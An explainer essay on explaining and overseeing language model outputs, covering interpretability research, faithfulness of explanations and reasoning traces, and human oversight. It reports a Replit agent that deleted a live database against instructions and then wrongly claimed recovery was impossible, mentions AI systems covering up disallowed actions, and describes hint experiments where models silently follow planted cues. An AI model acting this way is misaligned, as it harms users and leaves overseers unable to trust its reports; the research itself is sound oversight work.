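# Explainability and AI literacy in the oversight of language model outputs

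## What it means to understand and to oversee a language model's output

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it writes its answers one piece at a time. ChatGPT and similar products let people use such a model through a chat window, usually with web search and other tools. People use them to draft letters, summarise records and answer questions about law and health, and some of the output is wrong. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and has the power to correct, reject or stop its output.

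Explanations of how an answer came about are supposed to equip that person, as is AI literacy, the competencies that let someone understand, use and critically evaluate AI. Both sound helpful, but it is less clear exactly what the person would then know and what they could do with that knowledge.

A housing charity might use a language model to draft replies to tenants' letters, with an adviser reading each draft before it goes out. A tenant asks how much notice her landlord has to give, and the model drafts the answer "two months". If that is wrong, what would the adviser need to catch the error?

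### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits the tenant's letter into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns them into numbers. The model then combines these numbers with its parameters (also called weights), a very large set of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. This calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

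OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "right" a probability of 60 per cent, "around" 25, "back" 10 and "away" 5. A greedy rule always picks "right". A sampling rule picks at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "around" a quarter of the time. Software can also sharpen the odds before sampling with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, "right" rises to 83 per cent and "back" falls to about 2. Because sampling is random, the same letter from the same tenant can produce different replies on different days.

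Developers set the parameters by training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes training as guessing, checking and updating. The model receives the word "Mary" and computes probabilities for the next word. The training software compares these probabilities with the real next word, "had", and adjusts the parameters so that "had" becomes more probable. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real word, so a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The process repeats for the third word and so on through an enormous body of text.

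The resulting model is good at continuing text, but answering a tenant's question is a different task. So developers train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and then on human feedback, where raters judge answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers whose correctness they can verify, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, although people often picture it as a filter added to a neutral core.

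Many recent models also write a reasoning trace before the answer. They generate the trace with the same token-by-token procedure they use for the answer, then compute the answer from text that includes the trace.

This loop alone does not check the notice period against the law. But "just autocomplete" is still not a good description because, as Lin argues, it describes how developers trained the model and leaves out the product around it, which may search a database, run a calculation and feed the result back into the text. An adviser would want to know whether a given answer rests on a retrieved document or on the model's parameters alone.

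### Why nobody can read off the reasons

In a conventional program, someone could open the file and find the line that prints "two months" for a certain type of tenancy. A language model has no such line. Its parameters come from training rather than from a programmer, and they have no labels. The model combines them, layer by layer, into internal patterns that respond to features of the text, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each pattern responds to. Someone with access to the parameters could follow every multiplication behind "two months" and still not find anything that a person would recognise as a reason.

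*How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify people, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge among the people affected, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Each source calls for a different remedy.

Disclosure is the remedy for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most of the advanced models, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. AI literacy is the remedy for a lack of knowledge, and interpretability research is the remedy for scale. This research tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, for example by drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which internal features influenced one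 output.

None of these can replace the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the parameters of its model R1 and read its full reasoning traces. This removes much of the secrecy, but the parameters are no easier to understand. Interpretability research addresses the problem of scale, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that its results are so technical that mainly specialists can use them. Progress on scale therefore still leaves the adviser with the problem of literacy.

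### Five things called an explanation

Suppose the adviser wants an explanation of "two months". She could get at least five different things under that name.

An account of the internals would show which features inside the network raised the probability of "two". A reasoning trace would be whatever the model wrote before the answer, perhaps some lines about the type of tenancy and the date of the lease. She would probably not see the whole trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. If she types "why two months?", the model writes an after-the-fact explanation, which justifies the answer it has already given.

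A cited source is a link to the statute. The adviser can open it and see whether the law supports the answer, though it gives no information about how the model works. Documentation describes the system as a whole, including what the developer trained it on, how they tested it and how often it failed. The adviser might learn from it that the model is weak on housing law, but she would learn nothing about this particular letter.

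A link is good if the page exists and supports the claim, whereas an explanation presented as the model's own reasons is good if those were the reasons. For the second kind, researchers distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and usually credit the distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, while a plausible one convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

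An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. A model might answer "two months" because it confused two kinds of tenancy, and its explanation might lay out that confusion, in which case a good adviser will spot the mistake. An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. The model might produce "two months" because the phrase is common in letters of this sort, and then write a neat paragraph about a section of the housing act. This second case is the worrying one for oversight because the paragraph gives the adviser a reason to stop looking.

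Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer, and that developers optimise models for coherent and helpful text, which favours plausible explanations. Remarks like "I'm uncertain" may also be unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports experiments in which a change in framing altered what models wrote about their own state, although their functional state stayed the same.

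Measuring faithfulness is hard. A common test deletes the words that an explanation identifies as decisive and checks whether the answer changes. But an edit as trivial as removing a comma can change a model's answer, identical inputs can produce different answers, and models sometimes label a review as positive or negative even after every word of praise or blame has been deleted. An unchanged answer might therefore show that the explanation was false, while a changed answer might show only that the edited text looked odd. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

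Other evidence shows that explanations do carry information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test of whether other language models could predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The adviser can take only limited comfort from this, because she has one letter in front of her and cannot tell whether its explanation is one of the informative ones.

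### What people know about the chatbot they are using

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives the standard definition of AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents to develop a framework around five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. They hold that most people need to be comfortable with computers but don't need to know how to program.

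Some AI literacy content becomes outdated. In 2020, Long and Magerko wanted people to learn what AI is good and bad at, and they listed creativity and the transfer of knowledge between fields as things humans do better. A teacher would have to revise that lesson now. The question of how AI works has dated less, and the public knows little about it.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the published data. The largest group, 45 per cent, thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 per cent said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, while 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses and 6 per cent thought a human is typing in the background. Regular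 users did no better than everyone else, with 27 per cent choosing word-guessing and 44 per cent the database.

We should not judge this error too harshly, because the option counted as correct is itself a simplification, and a chatbot with web search does look things up. But it doesn't retrieve a finished, verified answer, and believing that it does could mislead our adviser. If "two months" had come from a database, someone would have put it there and presumably checked it. Mishra reasonably suspects that this belief leads people to trust answers too much, but the figures cover only what people believe, not how they behave when an answer is wrong.

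People can also know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing why. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and a majority said that it makes up things that don't exist. Fewer people know the terminology. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans, and 41 per cent of daily AI users, could correctly identify the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model).

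### What an overseer needs

Oversight requires more than knowledge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that. They regard oversight as effective only when all four hold to a degree that suits the situation.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference. The adviser must be able to change or withhold the draft, and the change must stick.
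- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would avert it. The adviser has to be able to see that "two months" is wrong, or at least that it needs checking.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone on the ninetieth draft of a dull afternoon may not manage this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly. An adviser whose bonus depends on the number of letters sent has a reason not to look.

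Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition, and their list shows the limits of what explanations and literacy could do even if they worked perfectly. They list explainability under only one condition, epistemic access. Even a perfect explanation would not give an overseer the authority to stop a letter or the energy to read it. They list training for the overseer under all four conditions, since it can teach people to recognise errors, notice when their attention is slipping, use the controls they have and understand what the role demands. But this training is for a particular job with a particular system, so it goes well beyond general AI literacy, and it cannot supply controls that the system lacks.

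Their list includes domain expertise, meaning competence in the task itself, as a separate item, and it may be the most important one for the charity. An adviser who knows that language models invent things has reason to suspect every draft, but she needs to know housing law, or have a statute to check, to find the draft that is wrong.

One hindrance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against the evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of it, the use of a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Good systems make it worse, because when a model is nearly always right, people sensibly turn their attention elsewhere, and after a long run without trouble, checking becomes a formality.

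On this account, three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An adviser who has no way to tell good drafts from bad ones is therefore not responsible for the bad ones, whatever her contract states. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

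Accountability differs from moral responsibility. In 2007, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A tenant who loses her flat over a wrong date can complain to the charity, and perhaps to a regulator or a court. The model's explanation of why it wrote "two months", however good, is no substitute for this accountability, because no forum can sanction a model. Accountability doesn't always improve oversight, though. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may let an output stand if they fear they couldn't justify the override.

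### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose the model drafts 100 answers for the charity, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three advisers each check all of them. The numbers are invented.

| Adviser | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct judgements | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 100% |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 | 20% |
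| Carla | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 | 80% |

Ben and Carla each agree with the model on 80 answers out of 100, but Ben stops 16 of the 20 wrong answers and Carla stops only 4. A manager who saw only how often they agree with the model would think they were equally critical readers. Carla accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, the same result she would get by rejecting every fifth answer without reading it.

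The last column is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts as right. It needs to be read alongside the share of right outputs accepted, because a person who rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero but be useless. A person who does well on both measures shows appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

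The number of correct judgements can be a badly misleading summary of the two. Ana scores 80 without opening any drafts because 80 of the model's answers are right. If Carla were given an explanation with each answer, and this made her more trusting of right and wrong answers alike, she might accept 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Her correct judgements would rise from 68 to 74. A study that reported only this rise would make explanations look helpful, even though two more tenants would receive wrong advice.

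Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is different from the false acceptance rate. Ben's false trust is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. Ana's and Carla's are both 20 per cent, although Ana accepts every error and Carla does not. False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If Ben checked 200 answers, half of them wrong, and accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, he would accept 115 answers, 20 of them wrong. His false trust would rise to 17 per cent even though he was no less careful.

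## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

An adviser who asks a model why it wrote "two months" cannot compare the reply with what the model computed. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made that comparison for a much simpler question, the sum 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, reached 95. The researchers also asked the model how it had found the answer, and it described its method incorrectly.

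### Two routes to 95

At school, most people learn to add the ones first. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5 to get nine tens. You can't be sure of the tens digit until you have added the ones.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two calculations in parallel, neither of which would be enough alone. Both use features, which are patterns inside the model that often correspond to something a person can recognise. The first calculation makes a rough estimate: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second uses only the last digits, so a feature for "6 plus 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

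No step here corresponds to carrying the one, because the rough estimate uses both numbers in full and nothing has to be carried over from the ones column. The last-digit calculation is more familiar, because it uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do.

The same "6 plus 9" feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is from 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period begins at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

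Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word, then for a brief explanation of how it had got there. Its explanation described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

The reply describes a correct way to add, and a reader could use it to confirm that 95 is right. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the model is likely to make mistakes. If the model carried ones, it should be more reliable on sums without a carry. In the mechanism the researchers traced, however, an estimate that is too far off would make the answer wrong by ten, whether or not the sum needs a carry. For 31 + 52, which needs no carry, a rough estimate of 90 instead of 83 would lead to 93.

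### How the researchers traced it

Neurons are the small units that do much of the model's calculation. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which makes neurons hard to interpret. So the researchers built a second model that imitates the first using more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

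In this replacement model, 30 million features replace the neurons, with only a few active at any time. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. For arithmetic, they could be more systematic by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. On these plots, a feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, and one for "6 plus 9" as a regular grid of dots.

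The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret these terms. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, and treat them as fixed. The method therefore doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

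To draw the attribution graph, researchers start from one output token, here "95", and work backwards, calculating how much each active feature contributed to it and to the features in between. With invented numbers, the feature for "the sum ends in 5" might receive 8 units of influence from the feature for "6 plus 9", 1 unit from a general feature for arithmetic and 1 from an error term. The full graph is too large to read, so software removes the parts that contribute little, and researchers group the remaining features by hand under labels such as "the sum is near 92".

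This describes the replacement model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change a feature in the original model and watch the output. Their simplest example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

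The researchers did the same with the *Polymer* reference. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. I doubt a merely convincing story about the graph would have predicted that 8. They also settled their labels and groupings before seeing the results of such tests. Some of the effects they measured inside the model follow automatically from the setup of the intervention, so they rightly give most weight to changes in the output.

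Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but needs more time for the tests.

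The housing adviser with ninety drafts would need 90 to 180 hours of a specialist's work to get one graph per letter. Each graph would cover one token, such as the "two" in "two months". At the same success rate, about 22 of the 90 graphs would give a satisfying explanation, and she would still have to look up the notice period.

### Why the model describes carrying the one

Human writing contains many explanations of addition, and nearly all of them involve carrying. A model trained to predict human text learns to produce such an explanation when asked. It learns to add in a different way, through adjustments to its parameters that make correct sums more probable. Nobody had written down the resulting method, so the training text contained no description of it to imitate.

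Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to these two separate learning processes. Nothing in ordinary training links them. A rater would approve of the answer about carrying because it is clear and mathematically sound, and the rater has no attribution graph to compare it with.

A true self-description may still be possible. When a model writes its explanation, its attention layers can draw on internal states from earlier in the conversation, which may contain some trace of how it reached the answer. But the model would have to learn to use that trace to describe what it did, and it doesn't learn this by imitating textbooks.

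One sum in one small model can't show how common the problem is, and Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases only as proof that such mechanisms exist. But the example does show that a correct answer followed by a correct and relevant explanation is not enough to establish that the explanation is faithful. Reasoning traces can also omit what caused an answer.

### An agent that was wrong about the backup

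In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software company founders, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands as well as write text. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives.

Lemkin posted what followed on the social network X. The agent wrote that it had panicked and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the rollback himself, and it worked.

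The remark about panic resembles the explanation about carrying the one. A human engineer might write it after such a mistake, and we learn almost nothing from it about what happened inside the model. The statement about the rollback was worse, because a user could have believed it and given up on the data. The right answer depended on how Replit's product worked, so the error wasn't really a failure of introspection. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. People expect someone who works inside a system all day to know how its backups work, and they can easily expect the same of an agent.

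Lemkin needed to know what the agent had deleted and whether he could get it back. A log of the agent's commands would show what it had deleted, as long as the platform's software wrote the log and the agent could not edit it. To find out whether he could recover the data, he could check the list of saved versions, read Replit's documentation, ask its staff, or restore a backup to a separate copy and look. None of this requires knowing how neural networks work. Someone with enough AI literacy to distrust the agent's account would still have to know that these records exist and where to find them.

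Logs don't show why an agent issued a command, but users often don't need to know. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app could no longer delete live data. This protects future customers even if nobody finds out what "panicked" referred to.

### Can a model learn to describe itself?

A log doesn't show how a model adds 36 and 59, because the calculation takes place entirely inside the model. Some researchers have therefore tested whether models can report on their internal states at all. Jack Lindsey, first author of the addition study, did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

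Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Self-reports are usually hard to check, but here the experimenter knew the right answer. Models could sometimes name the concept, though Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, did so in only about a fifth of trials. This suggests that models have some access to their internal states, but their reports are far too unreliable to establish what an agent was doing when it deleted a database.

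*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides further evidence by comparing a model's explanations with an outsider's. The experimenters replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour. The swap should have made no difference if explanations were only plausible stories about the question. A reasoning trace, which only the model itself can access, might explain some of this advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models write no trace and had the advantage too.

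In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public parameters, to describe its own workings. They first used existing interpretability tools to answer technical questions about the model, such as which inputs activate a given feature, or how its answer would change if they removed a hint from the prompt. Then they trained a copy of the model, and several other models, to give those answers.

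The two scores below rate descriptions of what an internal pattern responds to. The first measures how closely a description agrees with a reference description, for features that were not in the training data. The second measures how well a description predicts when the pattern is active, for whole internal states, which the training had not covered. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Model writing the description | New features | Whole internal states |
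|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B (close relative), trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (larger relative), trained | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B (different family), trained | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

Training helped a great deal with new features, where the untrained model did badly. On whole internal states, the copy beat a model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters. Li and colleagues call this privileged access. It seems to depend on internal similarity rather than anything like self-awareness, since the close relative did just as well as the copy, and the researchers found that a model explains another better the more similar the two are inside.

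The training is also limited by its reference answers, which come from other interpretability tools, so the trained model can learn those tools' mistakes. And describing what one feature responds to falls far short of answering "why did you tell my tenant two months?"

Nobody has a set of true explanations of that everyday kind to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) works around this by constructing "pseudo-faithful" explanations for simple tasks, such as judging whether a short message is positive or negative. These explanations are more likely than the model's original ones to pass a test of faithfulness. This approach is sensible, but the quality of the test limits how faithful the trained model can be, and the available tests disagree with one another.

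### Translating the internals into words

Researchers can try to translate a model's internal state directly instead of asking the model about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used two additional copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the state.

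The quality score is the share of the variation in the numbers that the reconstruction recovers. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The text can score well without being true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising drift.

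The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The tool's descriptions of the model's internals suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found a cause that engineers could confirm and remove: some prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language.

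The tool also produces false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong, so they look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other methods. In one check, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", and fed the change back into the model. The poem changed to match the edit only about half the time. The translator is itself a language model that writes plausible text, so readers need to be as suspicious of its output as of any other explanation.

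For years, Anthropic's team aimed mainly to fully understand how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what drove those decisions.

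Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Both teams are among the field's leading groups, and both still look inside models, but they no longer organise their work around a complete account of how a model works. People who oversee model outputs therefore shouldn't plan on getting one soon.

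### Who can use these tools

Specialists can already use tools for inspecting a model's calculations, and access is getting easier. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for listing the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, with open code and a demonstration that runs in a web browser. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

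An auditor with access to the model's internals can use such tools to find leads. If the model's parameters are secret, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents and had them investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The agents were better at finding the root cause with the tool than with the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing the training data. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important problems, so finding none should reassure an auditor only slightly.

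Doctors are further from being able to use these graphs. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs. Asked for one other symptom to check, the model suggests disturbed vision. The graph shows features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word isn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor would recognise the model's reasoning as sound diagnosis.

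But it was a textbook case, and a team of specialists drew the graph. In another example, a man has swollen ankles and gets short of breath, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Its written rationale lists his symptoms and possible heart conditions in a logical order. In the graph, the features for an acute heart problem helped produce the suggestion, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. A doctor could not tell this from the rationale. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their work is not a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

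A member of the public can use the browser demonstration to explore an open model, but not to examine an answer from a commercial chatbot. Even if they could, a list of internal concepts wouldn't tell them whether the answer was right, so the housing adviser should spend her time on the statute. Even someone with a legal right to an explanation of a decision would get little from an attribution graph.

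Some researchers want to build tools for people like her. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields ask questions in their own terms and order corrections, without knowing how AI works internally. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans an assistant, trained on many experiments on one model, that could answer questions such as whether the model wrote its reasoning after it had settled on an answer. Both are still plans. Such an assistant would also reply in fluent text, and its users would need some reason to believe it. Steinhardt proposes that it turn each question into a criterion that people can test, and produce data to match, so that they don't have to rely on its word alone.

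## Written reasoning that leaves out the reason

A specialist needs hours to draw and test an attribution graph. Testing a reasoning trace takes much less work if researchers plant the cause of the answer themselves. They add something to the question that should not affect the answer, check whether the answer changes, and read the trace to see whether it mentions the addition.

Ordinary questions contain such additions too. The tenant who wrote to the housing charity might have added that her neighbour, a retired solicitor, thinks the notice period is two months. If the model drafts "two months" because of the neighbour's opinion, but its trace covers only the type of tenancy, the adviser will believe that the answer is based on the law.

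### The hint experiment

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an authority's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but the cause never appeared in their written reasoning.

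Young's own version of the experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, and the software saves the answer and the trace.
2. The software picks one of the three wrong options at random and asks the same question again, with a hint that points to this option.
3. If the new answer differs from the old one and matches the hint, the case counts as influenced. All other cases drop out.
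4. For each influenced case, a judge (another language model) reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the faithfulness score is the fraction whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the hint moves 50 of its answers to the planted option. If 20 of those 50 traces acknowledge the hint, the score is 20/50, or 40 per cent. The other 30 traces, 15 per cent of all 200, don't acknowledge the hint that changed the answer.

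An overseer should care about that last figure as well, because the score does not reflect how often hints change a model's answers. Young found that Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 68 per cent, while Seed-1.6-Flash, from ByteDance, scored only 40. But hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often, in 45 per cent of hinted runs compared with 22. Multiplying each model's rate of changed answers by the share in which it did not acknowledge the hint shows that both models switched silently in roughly 14 per cent of hinted runs.

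Guessing can also distort the score. An unsure model may change its answer the second time anyway, and about a third of such changes will land on the planted option by chance. If 10 of the 50 switches above happened this way, there was no influence to report in those 10 traces, and the fairer score is 20/40, or 50 per cent. Young turned off random sampling, which should reduce the problem, but did not subtract chance matches.

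### One model, four scores

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint on exam questions from many subjects and on graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

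Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. One type, which reorders the options so that the planted answer comes first, rarely changed an answer. The other five add text, and they changed 10,276 answers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of the reasoning traces for those answers, or 69.7 per cent. Individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's size barely predicted its score.

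Young also scored the same traces with a different procedure. Software searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor" near "said", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three judge models voted on the traces without a match.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by the single judge (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 36 | 69 |
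| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54 | 97 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 70 | 60 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78 | 81 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79 | 88 |
| All five | 70 | 83 |

The two procedures' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's view. A trace might mention that view and then give seemingly independent reasons for the same option. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and often decided that it didn't. The adviser would want the stricter standard, because a trace that mentions the neighbour in passing and then cites the housing act still misleads her about what decided the answer.

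By the single judge's standard, models acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. This is a problem for everyday oversight because many tenants will tell the charity what they heard from a friend or an earlier chat, while few will send it a stolen answer key.

DeepSeek-R1 has at least four faithfulness scores: 39 per cent in Anthropic's test, 59 per cent in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), and 75 or 95 per cent in Young's test, depending on the procedure. Young attributes the gap with Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

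Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans gave the same test to a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, and it described the hint's influence only 7 per cent of the time. So reasoning training seems to have made written explanations considerably more faithful, though they still leave out a good deal.

### Does a trace have to mention everything?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint experiment sets the wrong standard because it counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of them out. When they applied other tests of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, more than half of the traces passed in some models.

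An omission is not the same as a false statement, but the difference matters to the adviser only when the omitted part is minor, and in these experiments the omitted hint changed the answer.

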